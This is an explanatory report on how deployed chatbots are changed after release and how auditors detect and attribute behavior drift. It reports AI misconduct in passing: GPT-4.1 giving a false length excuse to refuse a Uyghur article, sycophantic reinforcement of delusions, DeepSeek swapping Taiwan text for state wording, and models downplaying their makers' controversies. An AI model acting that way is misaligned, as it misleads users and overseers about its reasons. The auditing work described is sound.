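# Whose preferences change the behavior of AI models after release, and how this is measured

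## How a released model's behavior is changed, and who can change it

Companies usually keep changing an AI chatbot after they release it. They train the underlying model further, rewrite its hidden instructions, adjust filters and settings, and replace old versions with new ones. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to the models in ChatGPT for March 2026. Many groups want to influence these changes: contractors paid to judge answers, ordinary users, business and government customers, the company's policy staff, owners and executives, regulators, legislators, courts, and members of the public whom the company consults.

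After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). It rose again with later models, though nobody at the company had intended it. Did the change come from the users who had picked a playful setting, the staff who wrote that setting, or somebody else?

### The parts of a deployed system

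People use a deployed system, which consists of a trained model and its hidden instructions, filters, routing and settings. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) also distinguishes the model from the product a company builds around it. A company can change the system's default behavior (what it does when neither the user nor the business that built on it has asked for anything different) without changing the model.

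A company changes the model itself by training it further and releasing a new snapshot, often under the same product name. A snapshot is one fixed version of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. This is slow. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, between May 2024 and May 2025, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update often combined many small adjustments to training, and a candidate then went through test questions, hands-on trials by staff, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. Returning to an old snapshot is much faster because it still exists. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025. That June, it withdrew a snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected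 a rise in content flags.

Only the company that developed a model can change its weights, unless it publishes them. OpenAI did that in August 2025 with two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which other organizations can run and customize on their own machines. When OpenAI changes its closed models, it usually tells outsiders in a dated note of a sentence or two. In the note for March 16, 2026, it announced fewer teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" but did not describe the training that reduced them.

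The system prompt is quicker to change than the model itself. It consists of instructions placed before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, and an edit takes effect without any training. In April 2025 OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night, a day before it began the slower return to an earlier version of the model. In January 2026 it edited the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default. Business customers write their own instructions when they build on a model through its API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to it. The public can see only some of these instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* page publishes the core prompt for the company's Claude apps, but for current models it gives only the version used in some chats with web search turned off. Updates to that prompt do not apply to the API.

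A classifier, a program trained to sort messages into categories, can block a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter can change an answer before it reaches the user. The company can adjust both without retraining the main model. A user who gets a refusal has little way of knowing whether it came from the model or a filter.

Routing determines which model answers. In autumn 2025, OpenAI was sending the parts of ChatGPT conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models. On October 3, it announced that a retrained GPT-5 Instant now handled these parts equally well and would take over those routed from non-reasoning models. Users could find out which model was active only by asking. Customers also have some control over routing. In March 2026, enterprise accounts could still make the smaller GPT-5.4 mini their default for automatic routing.

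Product settings include the time a model spends reasoning before it answers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened that time for two of ChatGPT's thinking levels because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. It also shortened a third level by mistake, and restored it on February 4. The release notes list both changes under the February date, so a user who noticed hastier answers in January had no entry to consult. Users control some product settings themselves, including the thinking level, the base style and tone, and how many emoji ChatGPT uses.

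Users notice a model's withdrawal more readily than any other change. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, with no change to the API. When it withdrew the GPT-5.1 models that March, existing conversations continued on newer models. The company makes the decision, and users learn of it in time to object but not to prevent it. They objected again in November 2026, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans called the model's replacement inferior.

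An outside observer usually cannot tell which of these layers changed a model's behavior because, as Timoneda points out, companies disclose only part of the process. Timoneda held scripted conversations with six assistants, randomly varying the user's political identity, and compared two releases of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On abortion, the newer release no longer accommodated liberal users but still accommodated conservative ones. New training, a new system prompt or a filter could each have produced that shift.

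### How judgments become behavior

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The company then trains it on examples of good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it with more questions. Preferences enter most directly in the next stage. In the standard version, the model writes between four and nine answers to one prompt, and a rater, usually a contractor, ranks them from best to worst. The company trains a second model, the reward model, on many such rankings to give any answer a score. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the main model's weights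 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Reward models let a small number of human judgments influence a much wider range of answers. The reward model for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, was trained on 33,000 prompts and used to apply the raters' preferences to answers about subjects they had never seen. Companies now also use AI to compare some answers, which shifts part of the raters' role to whoever instructs the AI judge.

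Modern systems depend on more than one score. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals affects how the model behaves, so a company can change whose judgment counts even if raters and users judge answers exactly as before.

The goblins came from this process. ChatGPT had offered a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", which had a playful system prompt and a reward signal to encourage the style. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. When OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, the Nerdy reward signal tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. Over the course of training, mentions rose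 by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI's explanation is that training can spread a rewarded habit beyond its original setting, and that later training used the model's own answers as examples, including answers that mentioned goblins.

That is good evidence about the reward signal, though it comes from OpenAI's own investigation of data that outsiders do not have. The spread to other settings is an inference from the parallel rise. OpenAI reports no training run without the Nerdy signal, which would have shown how often the model would have mentioned goblins anyway.

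### Written rules and the order of authority

A company needs some description of a behavior to train a model toward it on purpose. A specification is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

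OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns a level of authority to every instruction, whether in the document or in a conversation. When two instructions conflict, the model is meant to follow the one with more authority. In the document, "developer" means a customer who builds on OpenAI's API, not the company that trained the model.

| Level | Who can issue an instruction | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
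| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec, its policies or a system message | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | API customers; OpenAI also writes defaults | Root and System instructions; customers can explicitly override the defaults |
| User | The person in the conversation; OpenAI also writes defaults | Instructions from any higher level; users and customers can explicitly override the defaults |
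| Guideline | OpenAI, through the Spec | Even an implicit cue from a user or customer |

The model should refuse a request for help making a bomb, because a hard rule forbids it. It should agree to talk like a realistic pirate, and that request also overrides the guideline against swearing, even though the user never mentioned swearing. Text the model comes across, such as a web page it has opened, has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some.

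OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Individual rules do move between its levels, however. The rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions dropped from Root to User, so users can now explicitly override it.

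OpenAI describes a division of labor in which it sets the boundaries, customers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work. This is a fair description of conversations, but OpenAI alone fills the top two levels of authority and decides how much to leave to customers and users. It also acknowledges that API customers may not know of its system messages, and that users may not know of those messages or the customer's instructions. Raters, regulators, courts and consulted members of the public have no level of their own, so they can affect the model's behavior only by changing what the company writes, trains, installs or is willing to release.

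### Influence, agreement and adoption

In March 2026 OpenAI retired ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. A user who disliked it but had told nobody would have gotten what she wanted without having any part in the decision.

Her preferences agreed with the model's behavior, but she had no influence on it. Agreement is the match between what a party wants and what the system does, whatever the cause. Influence is the difference between the observed behavior and what the behavior would have been without that party's input. The staff who designed the Nerdy reward had a great deal of influence without agreement. According to OpenAI, their work spread goblins through the model's answers, even outside the Nerdy setting, although they had not wanted this. A survey showing that a model's answers match a group's opinions is therefore not enough to establish whether the group influenced the model. That requires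 an estimate of how the model would have behaved without the group's input, which researchers can make in several ways.

Adoption is the acceptance of a party's proposal into a rule, specification or training target. It is easier to document than influence, because a changed text leaves a record, but it is easily mistaken for influence. For example, the Model Spec once advised models to show their work before answering a hard calculation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that newer models learn to do this in training without the advice. If someone persuaded OpenAI to restore the advice, their proposal would have been adopted, but the models would very probably answer as they do now.

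### From input to behavior

A preference typically goes through several stages before it affects a model's behavior. Someone provides an input, such as a complaint, a ranking, a contract term or a court order. People at the company decide whether to act on it. If they do, they turn the decision into a written rule or a training target. Training then changes the model, more or less as intended, and the rest of the deployed system shapes the behavior users see. The input can be lost at any of these stages.

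In October 2026, OpenAI still said that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, which it usually writes to describe behavior between the present and three months ahead. It gives four reasons for the gap. Training may lag behind a revision, may accidentally teach something that contradicts a rule, and cannot cover every situation that comes up in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Even if a model followed the Spec perfectly, the product could still behave differently, because the Spec covers the model and not memory, monitoring, enforcement or other parts of the product.

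Some inputs can change a model's behavior without a written rule. A rater's ranking, for example, goes into a training target. The shorter thinking times of January 2026 came from an observation about users and a changed setting, without retraining the model.

In November 2025 users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include the two words. Both had become more common, but the increase did not look especially alarming at the time, and OpenAI reports no fix from those weeks. Their use rose again with GPT-5.4, which users also noticed, and OpenAI traced the habit to the reward for the Nerdy setting. It then removed that reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it too mentioned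 goblins often, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against them to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that lets users remove it.

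## Detecting that a deployed system has changed

OpenAI traced the goblins using reward scores and training data that outsiders do not have. Outsiders can still run a longitudinal audit, which means asking a deployed system the same questions over time and comparing the answers. Without an audit like this, people who believe that a lawsuit or a wave of complaints changed a model's answers cannot show that the answers changed.

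### Fixed questions and stored answers

An auditor starts with a fixed list of questions, because a small change in wording can change the answer. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues wrote 573 questions about the election and asked each in 22 forms, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front. Another 32 unrelated questions brought the total to 12,638. From July 23 to November 12, 2024, they asked 12 models most of these nearly every day and the rest weekly, which cost about $33,500.

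They chose the questions to distinguish the effects of news from changes in the models. An answer about a candidate's record before 2024 should stay the same throughout the campaign, but a forecast of the winner can reasonably change. The unrelated questions came from tests of arithmetic, medicine and general knowledge. Eight of the models had no internet access, so news of the campaign could not reach them unless a company updated something.

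The auditor then has to turn written answers into numbers. Cen and colleagues converted each answer into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and measured its distance from the average answer to the same question. This method can pick up trivial changes as well as important ones. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to make a forecast both before and after September 3 when asked about vote shares by gender, but the opening of its typical answer changed from "It's not possible to accurately predict" to "I apologize, but I cannot predict".

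The answers shifted abruptly and lastingly on three dates. The October 2 shift affected only GPT-4o and coincided with OpenAI switching that name from a May snapshot to an August one. Cen and colleagues could not explain the shifts on September 3 and September 24. On September 3, several Claude and GPT models shifted together. Two rival companies are unlikely to have changed several models on the same day, and the researchers were querying a fixed, dated snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they had switched to a different model from the search company Perplexity that day, and another change to their own software at the same time could have caused the shift. Auditors therefore need to record their own setup as carefully as the answers.

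They also need to keep the answers themselves, because companies withdraw old snapshots. Timoneda could compare two releases of Grok only by using conversations saved in February 2026, since the older release, Grok 3, is no longer available to query.

### Telling a change from chance

Even an unchanged system can give different answers to the same question. Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, but when Cen and colleagues turned this randomness off, the answers still varied. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies process many requests together, and that the other requests in a group can slightly alter the calculation. The chip that handles the request can also affect the result.

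Suppose a system refused 2 percent of an auditor's questions last month, and the auditor suspects the rate is now 4 percent. With 100 questions a month, the auditor would expect refusals to rise from two to four. But a system whose rate stayed at 2 percent would produce four or more refusals about 14 percent of the time. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the difference between the two months, is 2.4 percentage points, larger than the 2-point change the auditor is looking for.

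Researchers commonly plan for a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. To achieve both, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The number of answers needed each month is therefore:

n = 2.8² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The auditor needs about 1,140 answers each month, or 2,280 in all. Telling 2 percent from 3 percent would take about 3,800 a month.

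The formula assumes that the answers are independent. A hundred questions in twelve wordings each give less information than 1,200 separate questions, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. For this reason, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treated the six paraphrases written for most questions as a single unit. Comparing each question with itself before and after a suspected change reduces the number of questions needed, because differences between the questions cancel out.

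An auditor can also measure the random variation directly by testing an unchanged model against itself, where the true difference is zero. Kaplan did this with two small open models and could then reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' variability and less from the AI judge that scored the answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

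The settings used in a test can also hide a change. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning turned off, the same model's answers became steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Auditors who don't record the reasoning setting could therefore miss a change in the model, or mistake a settings change, such as OpenAI's shortening of thinking times in January 2026, for new training.

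Chauvin and colleagues use a much cheaper method to detect that something has changed. They send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, a word or piece of a word, in reply. Some APIs also return the probabilities the model gave to its most likely replies. The researchers average these over several requests and compare the averages from two dates. They then shuffle the readings between the dates many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a gap. In tests on open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year.

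Researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches particular models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. But only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned the probabilities that the method needs. The method also cannot distinguish new training from new hardware, or show how the behavior changed. An auditor could use it to decide when to run a larger test.

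### Two weeks at a time: AI Watchman

The broadest regular audit of refusals is AI Watchman, an automated system described by Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, and 20 from research on Chinese censorship, and grouped them into 52 categories. They matched each topic with up to ten Wikipedia pages, which gave them 3,121 different pages. They saved one fixed version of each page and translated it into Chinese.

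Every two weeks, AI Watchman prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to repeat each Wikipedia page in its set. Wikipedia's tone is neutral, so a refusal probably reflects a page's subject more than its style. The program counts a reply as a refusal if it contains an error code or a phrase from a list the researchers compiled from the first round of replies. If a GPT model replies that a page is too long, the program tries again with the first 19,000 characters. Every week, the program also sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that flags potentially harmful text.

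In summer 2025, average refusal rates ranged from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1. The moderation endpoint flagged 2.4 percent of the pages. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese. On the Chinese topics, DeepSeek refused about 31 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 0.4 percent for GPT-5.

GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1, as OpenAI had announced it would, but nearly all of the difference comes from refusals that cited length. These made up about 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5 percent of GPT-5's. Without them, the refusal rates would be about 1.2 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1.1 percent for GPT-5. Length may not be the real reason for those refusals, though. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China because it was supposedly too long, yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

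Dai and colleagues also found changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. Its rates for related topics stayed fairly stable, and neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint showed a similar rise, so a general fault in the test is less likely. But each topic has at most ten pages, so GPT-4.1 refused at most six. The August 18 run also returned results for only 2,650 of 3,774 entries (a page can count under several topics). They report no repeated tests of the Israel pages, so the rise is only suggestive evidence of a change.

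The evidence on abortion is stronger for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-5. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate for the category went from zero to 20 percent. Two pages accounted for the whole increase, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and GPT-5's replies mentioned "detailed medical instructions or dosages". About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate reached 30 percent. Dai and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 to repeat four pages 100 times each:

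| Page | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion, newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements, not refused before | 75 |
| Skilled worker, an unrelated comparison | 0 |

GPT-4.1 also failed to repeat the "Abortion" page properly in the other 12 attempts. If its refusal rate had been 88 percent all along, the page would have escaped an explicit refusal in two successive runs only about once in 70 times, which supports the researchers' conclusion that refusals probably increased. The 75 refusals for "Anti-abortion movements" also show that a single run can easily miss a refusal. The researchers report no such repeated attempts for GPT-5, whose treatment of 62 pages varied between runs. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication that same week, but the timing alone does not show that the bill affected either model.

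Counting refusals would give a misleading picture of how DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan changed. In February 2025, before the regular audit began, Dai and colleagues asked it to repeat Wikipedia's text on Taiwan. It refused in English, Chinese, Spanish and French, but not in Russian. In April, it replaced the text with a passage describing Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman does not count such substitutions as refusals, so it would have recorded an improvement even though a user would still not have received the text.

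Missing data can also look like a change. DeepSeek's English refusal rate appeared to rise from 2.5 percent on August 14 to 4.7 percent on August 29, but missing pages almost certainly produced the rise. The later run covered only 1,480 entries and contained 69 refusals, fewer than the 96 in the complete run before it. Across all the runs, DeepSeek treated only seven English pages inconsistently.

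More repetition would settle many of these doubts, but it is expensive. One round cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Repeating every question 100 times would cost 100 times as much, so the researchers repeated only a few pages after the main test had raised a suspicion.

### The app and the API

All of these audits used APIs because software can send thousands of questions through them. Most people use an app, which may have a different system prompt, filters and routing. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether these differences matter. They started conversations with 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, apparent mania and similar subjects, and had another AI model play a trusting user for 20 turns. They ran each conversation with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the app and the API, making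 56 conversations in all. For the app, research assistants copied every message by hand.

Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviors, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four protective ones, such as disagreeing and suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. ChatGPT-4o averaged 12.7 points of harmful behavior per turn through the API but 7.4 in the app. Its protective score was 0.3 through the API and 2.4 in the app. An API test would therefore have made the app look considerably worse than it was.

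For ChatGPT-5, the harmful scores were 2.0 through the API and 2.3 in the app, a difference well within the margin of error. The protective scores were 5.1 through the API and 3.2 in the app, but with 14 conversations in each group, that gap could also be due to chance. The two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across all eight behaviors (1 would be perfect agreement). The main results held with each grader, including GPT-5 as an AI judge.

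OpenAI describes the API versions in this test as matching the models in ChatGPT. If the snapshots were the same, the gap for ChatGPT-4o must have come from another part of the deployed system, but the researchers could not see which part.

They also compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the automated benchmark they had adapted. On the same 14 opening messages, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as protective behavior in August. In October, it showed more protective than harmful behavior, by a similar factor according to the AI judge and by a factor of about 2.6 according to the human graders. ChatGPT-4o's API scores were about the same in both months, so a change in the testing method is unlikely to explain the difference.

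The reversal is large enough to be convincing despite the small sample, although Kaplan points out that the study does not state the smallest change it could have detected. The endpoint's name, gpt-5-chat-latest, refers to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is using at the time, so the reversal does not show that OpenAI altered a fixed snapshot. The retrained GPT-5 Instant of October 3 could explain the reversal if the October tests reached it.

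### Changes that affect only some users

Auditors who always query a system as an anonymous user can miss a change in how it treats particular people. Timoneda's experiment can catch such differences because it randomly varied the user's political identity. It included 7,500 conversations, 50 for each combination of system, topic and identity. In most of them, the user first revealed a view over several messages. The user then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for an answer. Two AI judges scored the replies and agreed on 93.9 percent of them.

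Timoneda counted a reply that described both sides without endorsing either as a refusal, and analyzed refusals separately from opinions. Gemma, Google's open-weight model, refused all 900 questions about abortion. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Scoring refusals as neutral opinions would have hidden this difference by making both models look centrist. All six systems readily adapted to the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, so an inability to adapt does not explain their restraint on abortion.

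The comparison of Grok releases used 250 conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and 250 with Grok 4.3 in July. In the table, 0 means abortion should always be illegal and 10 means it should always be legal. The averages cover only answers that took a position, with the number of those answers in brackets.

| User's identity | Grok 3: share answered | Grok 3: average position | Grok 4.3: share answered | Grok 4.3: average position |
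|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 (34) | 29% | 4.41 (44) |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 (44) | 15% | 5.05 (22) |
| Undecided | 0% | None | 7% | 3.30 (10) |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 (20) | 33% | 3.58 (50) |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 (2) | 16% | 0.83 (24) |

Grok's answers changed most clearly for strongly liberal users, from strong support for legal abortion to a position near the middle. Grok also became more willing to answer conservatives. The comparison for strongly conservative users is weak because Grok 3 gave them only two answers that took a position. With refusals scored as 5, the overall average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an ordinary bias score would have largely hidden these changes.

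Random assignment lets us attribute differences in one release's answers to the users' stated identities. It doesn't show what caused the difference between releases, because xAI may have changed many things between them. Timoneda notes that the new pattern fits Elon Musk's public statements, but this agreement is not evidence that he influenced it. xAI may have trained Grok to answer this way on purpose, or the pattern may be a side effect of training for something else, as OpenAI's goblins were.

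## Tracing a change to its source

Grok's answers about abortion changed between February and July 2026. To attribute the change to Elon Musk, or to xAI's customers, raters or critics, a researcher has to estimate how Grok would have answered in July without that party's input.

### Influence as a difference

Suppose Y is a behavior that an auditor can measure, such as the share of medical questions a system refuses. A party's influence on Y is:

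influence = E[Y(with the party's input)] − E[Y(without it)]

E stands for the expected value, an average over everything that varies by chance, such as the random choice of words or the order of the training examples. Statisticians use this notation for the effects of any treatment. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) applies it to AI systems, writing Y(π) for the outcome a conversation would have if the system chose its replies by method π.

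If a system refuses 18 percent of medical questions after a regulator writes to the company, and would have refused 13 percent without the letter, the regulator's influence is 5 percentage points. An auditor can measure the 18 percent but not the 13 percent, because the company did receive the letter.

A company can run two versions of its system at the same time and randomly assign each user to one. This measures the effect of deploying one version instead of the other, but doesn't show whose input led the company to build the new one.

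Researchers measuring a rater's influence also have to decide what to assume would have happened without her. The company would probably have hired another rater, who would have ranked most answers the same way. She may have had almost no influence compared with that replacement, but a lot compared with someone of opposite tastes.

### Before and after an event

An event study compares behavior before and after a dated event. In the simplest form, which *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) calls an interrupted time series, the researcher uses earlier readings to predict how the behavior would have continued without the event, then subtracts that prediction from the later readings. This requires an exact date and a series of readings on both sides of it, such as the fortnightly refusal rates that Dai and colleagues collect. The method gives the size and timing of a change,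 but that change is the event's effect only if nothing else disturbed the earlier trend.

A change that follows a model's release often has another cause. Brogly and McElroy (2025), in *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, measured 175 linguistic features of 451 million headlines and links. For each feature, they estimated the trend before a release, any immediate jump and any lasting change afterward. As a check, they also tested the dates of earlier models, including Gopher, a DeepMind model that the public could not use. They discarded 91 features that changed after ChatGPT or Copilot but also after earlier models. Only 13 features passed this check, and even those are uncertain because the analysis did not correct for similarities between neighboring days, which can make ordinary drift look significant.

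Auditors of chatbots can run a similar check, called a placebo test, by pretending the event happened in some other week. If 10 of 50 other weeks show an equally large change, the change in the real week is not unusual. *When Bots Join the Team* (2026), a study of bots in software projects, lists placebo dates among the designs that would strengthen its before-and-after estimates.

Expected events cause a different problem, because people may react before they happen. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined how a US presidential election affected conversations with AI. Voters knew the election date and political attention built up beforehand, so the study used the moment when the result was called. Companies may also expect a lawsuit, because lawyers often write to them before suing. If a company changes its system when the letter arrives, an event study of the filing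 date may find nothing. Retraining can also delay an effect by months. A short window will therefore capture the effects of edits to a system prompt but miss those of most retraining, while a long one will include many unrelated events.

Timoneda's comparison of Grok releases includes only two measurements, taken five months apart, so it cannot show an earlier trend. When strongly liberal users first asked a direct question, Grok 3 took a position 4 percent of the time. After they had pressed it twice, it did so 56 percent of the time. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 34 and 30 percent. The newer release was more likely to take a position at first and less responsive to pressure, and the position it took had also changed. These changes may have different causes.

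### Adding a comparison system

Difference-in-differences takes the change in the system affected by an event and subtracts the change in a comparable system that the event did not affect. In an invented example, somebody sues the maker of Assistant A over its medical answers, and an auditor asks Assistant A and a rival 1,000 medical questions before and after the lawsuit.

| Refusal rate (invented) | Before | After | Change |
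|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, with lawsuit | 10% | 18% | +8 points |
| Assistant B, without lawsuit | 8% | 11% | +3 points |

The estimated effect of the lawsuit is 8 − 3 = 5 points. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that Assistant A's refusals would also have risen by 3 points without the lawsuit, to 13 percent. If the answers are independent, the standard error is about 2 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 9 points. Subtracting the rival's change removes trends that the two systems share, but adds the random error in the rival's results.

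Suppose that the maker of Assistant A also released a new snapshot that week, for unrelated reasons, and that the snapshot alone raised refusals by 4 points. The lawsuit would then account for only 1 point. The auditor would still calculate 5, because the numbers in the table are the same. Asking more questions would narrow the confidence interval around 5 but would not bring the estimate closer to 1.

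If the new snapshot affects all subjects equally, the auditor could estimate its effect by also asking both assistants about tax law, which the lawsuit did not concern. If Assistant A's refusals of tax questions rose by 4 points more than its rival's, subtracting those 4 points from the original 5 would leave 1 point, the correct estimate of the lawsuit's effect. But if the company had released the snapshot because of the lawsuit, the lawsuit would have caused all 5 points. The refusal rates would be the same in either case, so the auditor would need to know why the company released the snapshot.

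The comparison also fails if the lawsuit affects the rival, which is a realistic danger because AI companies follow one another's legal troubles closely. Suppose Assistant B's maker read about the case and became more cautious, and this accounted for 2 of Assistant B's 3 points. Assistant A's refusals would then have risen by only 1 point without the lawsuit, and the true effect would be 7 points.

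Researchers sometimes have a better comparison. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions in the United States, Great Britain and Canada, where the platform had introduced an AI writing tool, with petitions in Australia. Before the tool was introduced, trends in Australia were similar to those in the other three countries. The researchers also estimated the effect week by week, which can show whether a gap opened when the tool arrived. Chatbot auditors rarely have such similar systems to compare.

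### Matching answers to published rules

When a company rewrites a published rule for its AI model, a researcher can test whether the model's answers change on questions that rule covers and stay the same on questions covered by unchanged rules. This requires dated versions of the rules, test questions for each rule, and snapshots of the model from before and after the rewrite.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test conversations covering 225 points in OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent, according to an AI grader. Guo and Wolfe attribute some of the difference to better alignment, but they also expected some increase because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. GPT-4o could lose marks for breaking rules that did not exist when it was trained. A researcher could separate the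 two explanations by grading both models against both versions of each rule. If GPT-4o already follows the new version of a rule, OpenAI may have written that version to describe what its models were already doing.

Outsiders can write their own tests of whether a model follows its developer's specification. *SpecEval* (2025) used one model to write prompts for each statement in a specification, another to answer them and a third to judge the answers. In its main results, the answering and judging models come from the same company, so a model that consistently misapplied a rule could still score well if the judge made the same mistake. Some rules also allow several answers, and a rule that permits both the old answer and the new one cannot explain why a model's behavior changed. Participants in Anthropic's Fellows program and their collaborators generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which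 principles conflict, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the specification they tested.

GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers regularly publish how well their deployed models follow their specifications. That would help outsiders connect a rule to a change in behavior, but they would still need to find out who persuaded the company to adopt the rule.

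### Testing for movement toward one party's views

A researcher can also compare a system's answers with what a person or group has said they want. Suppose an owner's stated position on a policy is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the system's average answer moves from 6 to 4. The gap between them has narrowed from 4 to 2, but it has narrowed just as much for every user, customer and politician whose position is also 2. The comparison is more informative on subjects where the owner disagrees with everyone else who has access to the company, especially if answers on other subjects stay the same.

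Researchers can compare a model's behavior with a party's interests instead of the party's stated views. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested how 21 models from seven companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies. Some companies' models played down their own makers' controversies, while others did not. This behavior serves the companies' interests, but the study does not establish why only some models show it. A company could have trained for it deliberately, or it could have resulted from a general policy of caution about accusations.

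### Removing judgments from the training data

Unlike outsiders, people inside a company can retrain the model without a party's judgments. Leave-one-out retraining removes one example at a time and measures how the behavior changes, which takes a great deal of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) used it to test 50 training examples on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. Because training is partly random, the researchers repeated every comparison with 50 random seeds, which took 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs.

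Influence functions estimate the effect of an example from a model that has already been trained:

influence of example i on f ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here f is the behavior of interest and ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i. The symbol ∇ means the rate of change as each of the model's weights changes. H is the curvature of the total training error, which describes how sharply that error rises when the weights shift. The formula first estimates how the weights would move if example i counted slightly more, and then how f would change as a result. A positive score predicts that counting the example more would increase f and counting it less would reduce f.

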